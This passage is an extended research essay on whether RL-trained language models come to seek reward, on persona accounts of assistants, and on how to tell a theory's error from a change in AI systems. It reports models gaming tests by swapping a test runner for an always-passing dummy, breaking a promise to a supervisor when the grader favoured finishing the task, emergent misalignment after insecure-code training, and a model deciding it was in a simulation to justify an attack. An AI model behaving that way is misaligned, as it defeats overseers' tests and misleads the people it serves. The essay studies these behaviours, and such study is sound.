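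The team trained the model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and textbooks describing a world where the grader rewarded a certain style of code. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt would not have worked well, since a capable model may disbelieve them or suspect a test. Preliminary experiments with such documents gave misleading results. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that European law required a particular style. It adopted the style because it inferred that the leadership must support European law. A model that learns only what the grader likes could similarly infer that users like it.

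The final method therefore sets the grader against someone else. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants style *f* and users want the opposite, and a second copy learns the reverse. The *grader gap* is

R(grader wants *f*, users want the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, users want *f*)

where R is how often that copy uses *f*. A positive gap means that beliefs about the grader have more influence than beliefs about users. The styles were trivial ones, such as single or double quotation marks, so that neither was the right answer.

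Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one long RL run of o3 that included no safety training. They averaged the gap over 14 coding evaluations, adjusting for how common each style was to begin with. The gap rose during training whether the grader was in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. It changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two of those other parties, which counts against the idea that later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to authority in general. The rise was uneven, and the evidence for it was mixed on two of the four main evaluations.

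The most striking result came from a test of honesty in which a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then couldn't finish its task without it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. At the early checkpoint, the first copy broke its promise 40 per cent of the time and the second 24 per cent. At the late checkpoint, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap had grown from 16 points to 78.

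The documents did not teach the late checkpoint to be dishonest, because it had broken the promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any of them. Its good behaviour also followed the grader, since it became honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents said that the leadership wanted the task finished.

The team tested the method on models whose leanings they already knew. It usually identified whom a model had learned to please. The exception was a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four evaluations. The team also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where cheating earned reward. On one style in short Python tasks, the average grader gap for gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, rose from 33 percentage points before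 that training to 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood's researchers had independently got the impression that Kimi had learned the cheating less thoroughly.

### Why this is not a reward maximizer

A model can have a large grader gap without caring about reward above everything else. The gap compares the grader's influence with that of one other party, and some unmeasured influence might be stronger than either. It also doesn't show whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. The style experiments don't make the model choose between reward and the task, because a program still works when it uses the quotation marks the grader prefers.

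Turner's 2025 post set a much stricter standard. His prediction fails only if standard RL produces a system that, across varied settings, chooses reward over completing the task more than 70 per cent of the time when it can have only one. The system must also try to influence the reward signal itself. Højmark and colleagues published one transcript that comes close to meeting the first condition. A user asked for an odd number, a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and a late checkpoint answered 4. But the team picked that transcript for illustration, and the model didn't tamper with the scoring.

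The trend comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This is weak evidence against the o3 result, because developers may have trained the two models very differently. Højmark's team had also warned that the method needs a lot of adjustment on each new model, so the failure may reflect a poor set-up. But it does mean we can't assume that all reinforcement learning on language models has this effect.

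### A set of tricks or a general drive

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Joey Yudelson and Vladimir Ivanov, mentored by Greenblatt of Redwood, examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They also started from gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. They let the models discover the cheats through reinforcement learning alone, whereas some earlier researchers had first trained their models on documents describing the available cheats.

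The models found many ways to cheat. In one environment the pair had tried to make sure that no single cheat would always work, but the gpt-oss model replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. It often wrote "let's cheat" before starting. Telling it during training never to cheat reduced the cheating only briefly.

Outside familiar kinds of coding task, the models made surprisingly little effort to find exploits. In a maze environment they could have searched the files for the reward function, but they usually didn't. On the few occasions when they did, they exploited it. Training made essentially no difference on tests for wider misbehaviour, such as sabotage or helping malicious users. Yudelson and Ivanov concluded that the models had learned a broad set of tricks and a mild inclination to use them. A general drive for reward should have produced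 fairly even gains wherever there was a score to exploit. They couldn't rule out that longer or more varied training would have produced such a drive.

Højmark's team interpreted their results as evidence of something broader, because the invented documents never mentioned the cheats that Redwood's models had learned. The two findings are compatible, since a model might readily give a grader what it already believes the grader wants, yet make little effort to find out what an unfamiliar grader wants. Such a model would be less alarming than an agent that hunts for ways to control its score, but developers would still have trouble trusting its behaviour on tests.

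Turner suggested in 2022 one way a set of tricks might become a drive. A skill for mazes gets stronger only when the agent is solving mazes, whereas thinking about reward might help with both mazes and sonnets, and so be strengthened by both. *Physics of RL* develops this idea in a simple mathematical model. In the model, reward-seeking thoughts come to dominate even if they are rare at the start, as long as the training tasks are varied enough. The rarer the thoughts are at the start, the more varied the tasks must be. This could explain why Yudelson and Ivanov's models, which were trained almost entirely on software tasks, did not develop a general drive to seek reward. But nobody has yet shown that real training runs behave like the model.

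Researchers are now trying to replace such arguments with measurements. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), Teun van der Weij and co-authors at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal way of working out which training pressures make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several RL pipelines and models. The method addresses a question left open by the o3 results, which is whether the grader gap rose because following the grader earned reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* shows that a trait can also spread merely because it tends to accompany something that earns reward.

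### Which claims were wrong and which were overtaken

The claim that RL agents by definition want reward was wrong. As with the coherence argument, anyone could have refuted it on paper at any time, because the policy-gradient update has never required a network to represent reward. Turner's own statement that reward reinforces whatever computation came before it was a smaller error of the same kind, and he fixed it within months.

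The argument from timing went out of date as a claim about RL agents because developers began to pretrain them. It still looks reasonable for a robot trained from scratch, and nothing that language models do bears on that case. But the systems had changed before Turner wrote the essay in 2022. GPT-3 was two years old, and OpenAI had already begun to train language models with reinforcement learning. The argument was therefore already an unsound reason to expect that future AI systems wouldn't seek reward. Turner did note in the essay that he hadn't analysed what happens when reinforcement learning follows pretraining, so a careful reader would not have applied the argument to o3.

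His prediction that RL-trained systems won't primarily pursue the reward signal has survived, but with less support than before. The Anthropic experiment still supports it, but one of the reasons for it no longer holds, and the o3 checkpoints moved in the direction he thought unlikely.

The worry that trained agents seek reward might have appeared on a list of discarded ideas in 2023, but it regained support when developers scaled up reinforcement learning again. The revived worry is narrower. The new results mostly concern models whose honesty depends on what they predict the grader will reward, and few concern an agent that seizes its reward button. The old argument relied on the definition of reinforcement learning, while the new evidence comes from models that had learned what a grader was before reinforcement learning began. People who predicted reward-seeking ten years ago identified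 a real danger, but most of them deserve little credit for explaining why it would arise.

It is still unclear how much of the revival is due to reinforcement learning and how much to pretraining. Turner's second prediction in 2025 suggests testing this by training a model on text that never mentions AI, rewards or graders, then giving it the same reinforcement learning. If the model still came to seek reward, the old worry would have been closer to the truth than Turner allowed, and his argument from timing would have been wrong even for agents that start out knowing nothing about reward.

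## Language models as simulated characters, from chat to agents

Turner thought that a language model might seek reward partly because it was imitating the reward-seeking machines in its training text. This fits a wider account of language models, in which users talk to a character that the model simulates. The account began with models trained only to predict text. Researchers have since extended it to assistants and agents with extensive further training, and some have tried to predict where it will stop working.

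### A simulator and its characters

A writer called janus set out the idea in *Simulators*, which the alignment company Conjecture published in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Alignment researchers had long sorted imagined AI systems into agents that pursue goals, oracles that answer questions truthfully, genies that carry out orders, and tools that do one job. After many hours of generating text with GPT-3, janus thought GPT-3 fit none of these categories. It could play a smuggler working out whom to bribe at the border, and would just as readily write the scene in which the police catch him.

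janus compared GPT-3 to the laws of physics. Those laws govern everything a student does in an exam, but nobody who sees a wrong answer concludes that physics hasn't mastered the course. The network that works out what text comes next is the *simulator*, and the people and things in the text are *simulacra*. Knowledge and goals belong to the simulacra. If GPT-3 answers a question badly, the prompt may simply have called up someone who wouldn't know the answer.

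Pretraining also gave a reason to expect the simulator to have no goals of its own. It only scores a model's predictions of existing text and, unlike RL, never rewards the model for the consequences of its output. janus therefore stated that the essay described learning by prediction "as opposed to RL".

The essay also offered an early explanation of theories being replaced because AI systems had changed. janus gave three reasons why the field had concentrated on agents. There was a theoretical argument that agents were dangerous, RL looked like the route to powerful AI, and people would build agents because agents are useful. janus still found the first reason compelling, but GPT-3 had cast doubt on the other two. Both have since become more plausible again, because developers now apply heavy RL to language models and sell the results as agents.

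Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, later called the core thesis wrong in a comment on *Simulators*, using an example from Yudkowsky. The internet probably contains a list of large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Whoever made the list only had to multiply primes, but a model that predicts it has to factor each number, which is far harder. Predicting a text can therefore take abilities that its author never had. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, defended the essay as a rough guide to behaviour. In his view, people can guess how a model will continue a text by asking what sort of process probably produced it and what that process would write next. He didn't claim that the network runs a simulation internally, and he limited his defence to models that have only been pretrained.

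Alexander (2023), in *Janus' simulators*, had gone further. He thought that trained assistants were still simulators, which post-training had fixed in a single role.

### How post-training picks a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, developed that suggestion into a framework in *The Persona Selection Model*. They call a character that a model can simulate a *persona*. In their example, Linda asks David for a reference, not knowing that he wants the same job. To continue the story well, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. Pretraining on millions of such texts teaches a model to portray a huge range of people, fictional characters and machines.

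Developers can get a crude assistant from a pretrained model without any further training. They show it some conversations in which a character called the Assistant is helpful, add a new question, and let it write the Assistant's next reply. According to Marks and colleagues, post-training doesn't change this basic arrangement. It changes the model's idea of who the Assistant is, because each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer. In the strictest version, this works like Bayesian updating:

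probability of a character after an example ∝ probability before × chance that this character would give that answer

Some of the best evidence comes from a finding called *emergent misalignment*. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to respond to ordinary programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

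Suppose that a model starts out nearly certain that the Assistant is competent and honest. The figures here are invented.

| Character | Probability before | Chance of writing insecure code unasked | Probability after one example | Probability after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 98% | 1% | 52% | 2% |
| Careless | 1.5% | 30% | 24% | 25% |
| Malicious | 0.5% | 90% | 24% | 74% |

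Real training takes far more than two examples, but the effect would be in the same direction. A malicious character also praises Nazis, so training a model on the code also makes it hostile.

Suppose the user asks for insecure code to show a class what to avoid. A helpful assistant would write it as readily as a malicious one would. If every character complies 90 per cent of the time, training on the example doesn't change how probable each character is. Betley's team found no broad hostility in models trained on the same insecure answers paired with requests of this kind. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in the school play, which won't teach the child to bully.

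Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this into a technique in *Inoculation Prompting*. They put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example and left it out when testing. The models still learned to write insecure code but showed almost none of the wider hostility. A similar-looking instruction that didn't mention any flaw in the code had no such effect, so the instruction's meaning mattered.

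Another of the team's findings fits this account less well. Models became misaligned after training on answers that showed nothing worse than odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model still "perceives" malign intent in these answers. That may be true, but few people would have predicted that a model would link such tastes to a malign character, and an account is hard to refute if its proponents can find a suitable character after every result.

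### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers have also looked for the characters inside the networks. Marks and colleagues report that Wang and others found a feature in GPT-4o that became more active after training on misaligned answers. Turning it up or down made the model more or less hostile. In pretraining documents, the feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Steering a single feature caused a well-behaved model to give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and steering could also bring misaligned models back almost to normal. The team searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found stories of villains and domination.

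A rival explanation, given in the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), is that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training. Vetter and colleagues found some support for this too, since the fine-tuning also suppressed features connected with safety and with being an assistant. But erosion alone doesn't explain why fine-tuning on the same code does much less damage when the user asks for that code.

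These features came from sparse autoencoders, and their labels can be misleading. Changing a model's training data provides a test that doesn't depend on these features. According to Marks and colleagues, Tice and others did this in 2026 by adding descriptions of AI systems to pretraining data. The resulting assistant behaved worse when the descriptions showed bad behaviour and better when they showed good behaviour.

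### The coin that came up heads

If post-training changes only the Assistant, the model's other predictions should stay the same. Marks and colleagues tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an unfinished message in which a user offers two tasks and promises to flip a coin to choose between them. Heads means calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, one of the model's favourite kinds of task, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. The message stops just before the user gives the result.

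Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. It was writing the user's words at that point, not the Assistant's, and a pure predictor would have treated the coin as fair. The test was run in 50 versions, with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped. The pretrained model from which Anthropic made Sonnet 4.5 typically stayed near 50 per cent, while Sonnet 4.5 systematically favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred.

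This rules out the view that a trained assistant is still purely a predictor, but it doesn't settle what else the assistant is. The network itself may have acquired preferences that match the Assistant's, or it may have learned to expect stories that turn out well for the Assistant. Or the Assistant's traits may have spread to every character the model portrays, in which case the goals still belong to a character. Marks and colleagues don't think their evidence does much to decide between these possibilities.

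Proponents of the simulated-character theory also interpret the evidence in its favor when models behave in ways no person would. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 first wrote that this was incorrect and then that it was correct. They suggest that the model was trying to portray a coherent character and failing, like an actor given contradictory stage directions. That is plausible here, but if all inhuman behavior is explained this way, none of it can count as evidence against the theory.

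### When the account should weaken

One of the two reasons Marks and colleagues had to expect an assistant's goals to come from its character is that post-training mostly draws out abilities the model already has. This may change if developers scale up post-training massively, because RL can create goal-directed behaviour from scratch. AlphaZero, for example, learned to pursue a win without any human character to draw on.

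The other reason is that adapting a character is easier than building a new kind of agent, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for several purposes. That should hold as long as developers train models to do things that a person in a text might do. It might not hold in very novel settings, such as reading raw data from industrial sensors or directly running machinery in hundreds of scattered factories, because nobody in the training text shows how to do these things.

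Although post-training grew substantially during 2025, Marks and colleagues wrote that they had "not intuitively found" their account becoming a worse guide to behaviour. They thought it could plausibly become much less useful later. They see these models every day, but their judgement about 2025 is an impression rather than a measurement. It may also depend on Claude, which, according to one outside researcher, gets more character training than any other model.

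Text by and about earlier AI systems enters the training data of later ones. In an example from *why simulator ais want to be active inference ais*, a model finds a good way to explain a formula, people learn the explanation from ChatGPT and repeat it in papers and blogs, and the next model's training reinforces it. Marks and colleagues think such text may gradually build up a concept of an AI assistant that later models can use. This loop runs from one generation of systems to the next, unlike Hacking's looping effect, in which people change when they learn how others classify them.

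Pretraining on text about earlier AI systems could keep the persona account true while making it harder to test. Suppose RL gives the agents of 2026 a habit that no earlier character had, and people write about it. The models of 2028 might then learn the habit from pretraining, so researchers could no longer treat it as a sign that RL had created something new.

### Split personas

Dubiński and colleagues found that training a model on insecure code can still cause some misalignment even when the training requests openly ask for it. GPT-4.1 trained this way gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the questions were worded like the training requests. For GPT-4o the figure was only 0.3 per cent.

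Mixing in good examples hid the problem in a similar way. The team trained GPT-4o on nine parts insecure code to one part helpful conversation, and fewer than 0.4 per cent of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. Telling the model to format its answers as Python code raised this to 25 per cent. In another experiment, the only harmful training examples were poisonous fish recipes. The resulting model gave harmless answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. So the training taught the models to portray different characters in different contexts.

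Jan Betley extended this to reinforcement learning in *RL creates split personas*. If cheating earns reward in some coding tasks, training pushes the model towards both "cheating is fine" and "cheating is fine in tasks like this". Training on other tasks cancels the general lesson but leaves part of the specific one. The model ends up adopting whichever persona tends to earn reward in the situation at hand, along with that persona's beliefs. Betley ran no new experiments for the essay and calls the idea "far from being proven".

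His most worrying example is an incident Anthropic reported. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a software package would be an attack if it was on the real internet. It then decided it was in a simulation because it did not recognize the authorities that certified its connections, although those authorities were genuine. Betley points out that if training rewards hacking and never penalizes a model for hacking the real internet, concluding "this is a simulation" can only help the model.

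Marks and colleagues had already described something similar. Suppose a model can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to portray Alice as a liar, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives its users although neither character lies, and studying Alice would not reveal the deception.

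Betley compares his account with the grader-gap experiment on o3, which suggests a single persona that works out what each grader wants. He isn't sure which account is better. Split personas explain why a stray word like "fishing" can set off bad behaviour, but not why models talk more about graders as RL goes on. He thinks there is about a 30 per cent chance that models learn to use "the grader would want this" as an all-purpose excuse. One of Højmark's co-authors replied that the excuse may be part of the story, but that reasoning about graders also seems to earn more reward by the end of training, even without misbehaviour.

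The same reply mentioned a result from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Training Claude Opus 4.8 on a broad range of real cheats made it strongly reward-seeking but not generally hostile, much as Yudelson and Ivanov had found with other models. A simple persona account would predict hostility, since cheaters tend to be bad in other ways. A defender could answer that when a model first persuades itself that a cheat is allowed, its reasoning has the same effect as an inoculation prompt. That is a reasonable guess, and researchers could test it by checking whether models become hostile when they are trained to cheat without first justifying it.

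Other evidence is ambiguous. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reports that models trained with RL on tasks with checkable answers respond less to instructions to adopt a persona than models trained in other ways. Either RL has made the Assistant character harder to displace, or characters have less influence on what these models do.

### What a stated limit is worth

In 2022, janus limited the scope of *Simulators* with the phrase "as opposed to RL". If a heavily trained agent turns out to have goals that belong to none of its characters, *Simulators* will therefore count as replaced because the systems changed, not because it was wrong. Since the limit is in the text, readers won't have to rely on a defender's account of what the essay meant, as they must with MIRI's cauldron example. Readers who ignored the limit were still mistaken, as were those who, Habryka complained, inferred that language models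 could never surpass people at various tasks.

Marks and colleagues didn't say how much post-training counts as massive, so their limits are harder to check than Hubinger's warning about RL on long real-world tasks. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes RL as already using about as much compute as pretraining, or more, and warns that an assistant's character may drift under it. If so, developers may already have passed the limit on post-training without anyone being able to say when.

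Given their remark about 2025, the year OpenAI released o3, they can't blame later and heavier training if o3's growing grader gap conflicts with the persona account. It isn't clear that the gap does conflict with it, since a candidate who tells examiners what they want to hear is a familiar kind of person. Højmark's co-author admitted being unsure what the persona account would have predicted about these results.

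Knowing exactly where a framework applies is of little use if it predicts nothing definite there. The persona account is more useful when it forecasts the effect of a change in training. For example, it implies that stories about well-behaved AI will produce better-behaved assistants. Betley has made a similar forecast. Anthropic reported that its newest model stopped when it realized it was working in a real environment. Betley suspects that this model had simply had less RL, and expects that more RL in environments where hacking is rewarded would teach it to decide that it was in a simulation after all.

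## How to tell error from change

*Simulators* stated the limit of its framework more clearly than most, and people later disputed whether the other frameworks had been wrong. The cases suggest five tests that help settle these disputes.

### Five tests

The most direct test is whether a claim still holds for the old systems. The steam manual passes, while phlogiston and the DeepMind team's prediction about SAE probes fail. If a claim fails on the systems it was about, it was an error, even if those systems later changed. A claim that passes may still have misled people who extended it too far, as Phillips's curve did when economists used it to choose between inflation and unemployment.

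Judging whether people extended a claim too far requires knowing how far it was meant to apply, so it matters whether anyone stated its scope before the systems changed. A limit stated only after a failure is weak evidence of the intended scope, because people can choose a limit that excludes any failure they have already seen. Gergen and his critics had trouble settling their dispute partly because psychologists had seldom stated the limits of their claims in advance.

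Some proponents predict what would make their framework fail. Marks and colleagues expect the persona account to weaken if post-training begins to teach models new abilities instead of drawing out old ones. Researchers can test for this, but the evidence so far conflicts. In one study that Marks's team cites, language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, while in another, small models appeared to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. When a critic predicts the failure, the prediction can instead be evidence that the theory was wrong, as Friedman's was for the Phillips-curve menu.

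Another test is whether the newer theory also does better on the old systems. If it does, the older theory was missing something all along. For example, the Lorentz rule is more accurate than the Galilean rule even for carriages, but a diesel manual is no help with a steam engine. Sometimes neither theory does better. In the worked example of the Phillips curve, the equations with and without expectations fit the early years equally well, so we can't tell from those years which is right.

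Finally, when developers bring back an old feature of AI systems, such as reinforcement learning, a framework that was right about it should regain support. But a conclusion can also regain support for a different reason, as the worry about reward-seeking did after OpenAI and Apollo Research tested o3. One should therefore check whether the old reasoning has recovered along with the conclusion.

### The cases compared

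In the table, "mixed" means the evidence points both ways, "undecided" means there isn't enough evidence to say, and a dash means the question doesn't apply.

| Claim | Holds for the old systems? | Scope stated beforehand? | Failure point predicted by proponents? | Successor better on the old systems? | Support returned with the old feature? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early predictors of protest against the Vietnam War | Yes | No | No | No | Undecided | Change, but error if used as a law |
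| Phillips curve as a description of British wages | Yes | Mixed | No | Undecided | Undecided | Change |
| Phillips curve as a menu for policy | No | Mixed | Mixed | Yes | Undecided | Error that a change exposed |
| Coherence argument | No | No | No | Yes | — | Error |
| SAE probes cope better with unfamiliar prompts | No | Yes | No | Yes | — | Error |
| SAEs recover a network's true concepts | Mixed | No | No | Undecided | — | Undecided, probably error |
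| A powerful maximizer with a crude goal is dangerous | Undecided | Mixed | No | No | Undecided | Probably change |
| A usable specification of human values will be hard to get | — | Mixed | No | — | — | Error, though disputed |
| Language models will make no interesting discoveries | Undecided | Mixed | Mixed | Undecided | — | Error if read broadly, otherwise undecided |
| RL agents want reward by definition | No | No | No | Yes | Mixed | Error |
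| RL agents form other goals before they can think about reward | Undecided | Yes | No | No | Undecided | Probably change |
| A model trained only to predict text has no goals of its own | Yes | Yes | No | No | Undecided | Change, where people applied it to assistants |
| An assistant's behaviour comes mainly from its character | — | Yes | Mixed | — | — | None yet, still in use |

The case that a theory was wrong is strongest where its claim fails on the old systems and a rival does better on them, as with the coherence argument and the SAE probes. The case that the systems changed is weaker, because showing that a general claim was true of the old systems takes evidence from many of them. For two of the alignment claims, the relevant systems hardly exist. Nobody has built the powerful maximizer in the cauldron story, or trained a robot from scratch until it was clever enough to understand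 its reward button.

The column on returning features contains no clear result, because an old feature seldom returns without other changes. Developers brought back heavy reinforcement learning, for example, but applied it to pretrained models. Economists have the same difficulty. Even if inflation expectations became as steady as they were under the gold standard, most of the economy would still differ from the Victorian one.

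A dash in the first column can mean that a claim was a forecast, such as MIRI's forecast about specifying human values. Pointing out that developers later built a different kind of system would not defend that forecast, because it was about what developers would be able to do.

Adding up the answers in a row would be a mistake because they overlap and some matter more than others. A claim that is false of the systems it was about is wrong, even if its scope was carefully worded.

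### Sorting claims instead of frameworks

The table lists MIRI's picture of AI as two claims, one that probably became outdated because AI systems changed and one that was probably wrong from the start. A single verdict on the whole picture would ignore one of them. The dispute over *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* made little progress partly because one side was attacking a different claim from the one the other was defending.

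Turner assessed his own essay claim by claim and withdrew only the argument from timing. In his 2025 post, he lists three main claims, all of which he kept, and admits that the original essay set out only two of them separately.

The same problem arises in ordinary studies of language models, which are often out of date when they appear. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The title uses Cronbach's metaphor, but Iacono doesn't estimate a rate of decay. The newest model each study tested was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared (395 for journal articles and 56 for preprints). In 35 of the 40, at least one of the model families tested already had a publicly available successor. Only three studies had clearly rerun any of their tests on a newer model.

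A finding does not become false because the model it tested is now old. If GPT-4o answered 68 per cent of some questions correctly in September 2024, that stays true when better models arrive. A broader claim based on the same experiment, that large language models answer 68 per cent of those questions correctly, may not stay true. Iacono therefore recommends deciding claim by claim what needs updating.

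Iacono also ranks claims by how quickly they go out of date. Claims about what current models can do, or which is best, may be outdated after one major release. Claims about how a product behaves, such as which requests it refuses, are also likely to become outdated when its developer changes it. Claims about why models make certain mistakes vary more in how long they last, since a pattern of mistakes can persist while scores improve. Findings about people and institutions, such as whether students trust a chatbot, often last longest.

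This ranking is plausible, but nobody has tested it. The alignment cases offer a little support. Ruthenis's broad forecast about what language models could discover failed within three years, while the principle that training can't directly reinforce a thought that never occurs applies to both robots and language models. But the ranking indicates only how soon a claim may need checking, and a false account of why models fail can last for years if nobody tests it.

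Iacono's figures describe only those 40 studies. Iacono found candidates with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, picked studies by hand to cover a wide range of subjects and methods, and stopped at 40 for practical reasons. Iacono followed no fixed search procedure, and nobody independently checked the selection or the coding. Every study included an OpenAI model, which may reflect the search as much as the field. So the audit doesn't show that seven in eight studies of generative AI include a superseded model family. It may also make the studies look more current than they were, because it counts the newest model each study tested, even where most of the analysis used older ones.

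In *Frontier Lag*, a preregistered study, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched systematically and identified 18,574 papers that tested language models. Typically, the models were well behind the best available at the time. An estimated 52.5 per cent of the abstracts they checked stated conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. If such an abstract says that AI can't diagnose a disease and next year's model can, the conclusion was too broad even though the measurement was correct. But the newest model might also fail. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, and they warn that how far a model was behind the best available doesn't measure how wrong a study's conclusion was.

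### Testing systems that are no longer available

Researchers often can't check whether a claim still holds for the old systems, because companies have withdrawn them. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) measured how consistently language models identified the structure of a prompt. The measurements ended in June 2026, and by August the hosting company had dropped ten of the fifteen models named in the study, including four of the eight in its main ranking.

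An earlier version of Sarkar's study reported that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu, two Chinese companies, were inaccessible. Sarkar later found that the study's software treated any answer that took more than 60 seconds as a failed connection. That probably explains the result, but the host had retired the original models, so Sarkar could not confirm it and withdrew the claim.

One host had dropped these models, but they were open, so a laboratory with the weights and enough hardware could still run them. When a company retires a private model, outsiders usually cannot run it. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, found 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of 5,242 papers. About 78 per cent of the mentions were of commercial models. In 41.6 per cent, the model's retirement date fell within two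 years of the paper's publication, and in 2.9 per cent the model had already been retired when the paper appeared. A third of the papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5 came out after Anthropic had retired it. The count excludes papers whose abstracts named only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", which may be even harder to repeat.

Scientists also stop using models sooner than they once did. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked the use of 62 models in research. The paper defines a model's lifespan as the time its use stays above half its peak. Each later year of release was associated with a 23 per cent shorter lifespan, so a model released three years after another would have less than half its lifespan. The trend may be exaggerated because the newest models have not been out long enough to show a long lifespan, but Trišović still found it after excluding models below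 a minimum age, using several different cutoffs.

Even a model that is still available can give misleading results when researchers test it again. For *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. Daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about a fifth of the variation in its average score. A researcher who tested it on a Monday morning and again on a Saturday night might therefore think an old finding had failed. Spreading the tests over a week or more would reduce this risk.

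Records can partly replace systems that are no longer available. Economists can't rerun the British economy of 1900, but they have its wage figures. Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs and could repeat most of the analysis from them, though they don't show how the model would have responded to other prompts. Researchers can also train new systems of the old kind. A small RL agent trained from scratch would be a fair test of some claims about the agents of the 2010s, but there is no equally cheap substitute for a retired commercial model.

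### The objection that every failure is an error

One might object that a good theory of AI should cover new systems as well as old ones, so any theory that fails when systems change was a bad theory. Thermodynamics applies to both steam and diesel engines, and perhaps alignment researchers should have been looking for similarly general principles.

*The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (Kuhn, 1962) gives this objection its best support. Kuhn argued that Einstein had shown Newton to be wrong, against the common view that he had not because Newton's equations still work for slow bodies. Even where the two theories give the same numbers, they describe mass differently, since mass is always conserved in Newton's theory but can turn into energy in Einstein's. So a theory can predict the old AI systems accurately and still misdescribe them, which is why a "yes" in the table's first column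 should be read cautiously.

Kuhn was writing about rival accounts of the same natural world. He argued that new theories arise from persistent failures of old ones, so the two cannot both be right. He allowed that a new theory might deal only with things nobody had known about before, but thought this almost never happened in a mature science. In engineering, it can happen whenever people build something new. A manual for diesel engines doesn't contradict a manual for steam engines, and a correct account of how language models learn to portray characters need not contradict a correct account of an AI that plays Atari games.

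Treating every limit as an error would also favor vague claims. The broadest claim about war protesters holds for longer than the specific one about the students of 1965 only because it is so vague. The specific claim's narrow scope is a shortcoming, but it doesn't make the claim false.

The objection succeeds against claims that people made without limiting which systems they covered, such as the coherence argument and the abstracts about AI in general. If a new system contradicts such a claim, the claim was wrong, because it covered that system too.

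### The excuse that the systems changed

The opposite danger is that people could use "the systems changed" to excuse any failed theory. Defenders of Newton said Einstein had refuted only the extravagant claims of some incautious Newtonians. Kuhn replied that the same argument would protect any theory that had ever worked. The phlogiston theory explained why things burn and why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. If chemists had claimed only that it explained these things, nobody could have challenged it.

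People who defend theories of AI have more opportunities to attribute a theory's failure to a change in the systems, because a new kind of system soon appears. *Reward is not the optimization target* is a mild example. The essay originally said that its key lessons probably applied to the general case, but Turner later added a note that narrowed its scope. He dated the note openly, and the narrower claim may well be true. But a record of past theories should also include the broader claim of 2022, which Turner no longer defends.

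A limit on a theory's scope is credible if the theory's proponents stated it before the theory failed and tied it to something that others can look for. Hubinger's reference to reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks meets both conditions, but "not yet AGI" does not.

Limits that people add to a theory later can still be correct, but they narrow where the theory can be used. Kuhn pointed out that scientists who restrict a theory to what it has already explained can no longer rely on it when they study something new. The same applies in alignment. If someone defends the cauldron argument against the evidence from GPT-4 by saying it was only ever about systems with a utility function, they can't then use it to warn about language-model agents without giving a further reason why it applies to them. If they do so anyway, they have dropped the limit, and GPT-4 counts against the argument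 again.

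## What each kind of turnover does to the catch-all probability

A researcher can count how many of a field's abandoned theories were wrong and how many were replaced because the AI systems changed. The researcher still has to turn those counts into a probability for the catch-all hypothesis that every current theory is wrong. Many philosophers doubt that anyone can assign this probability. If they are right, past turnover can't be used to estimate it, whatever caused the turnover.

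### Making room for a new theory

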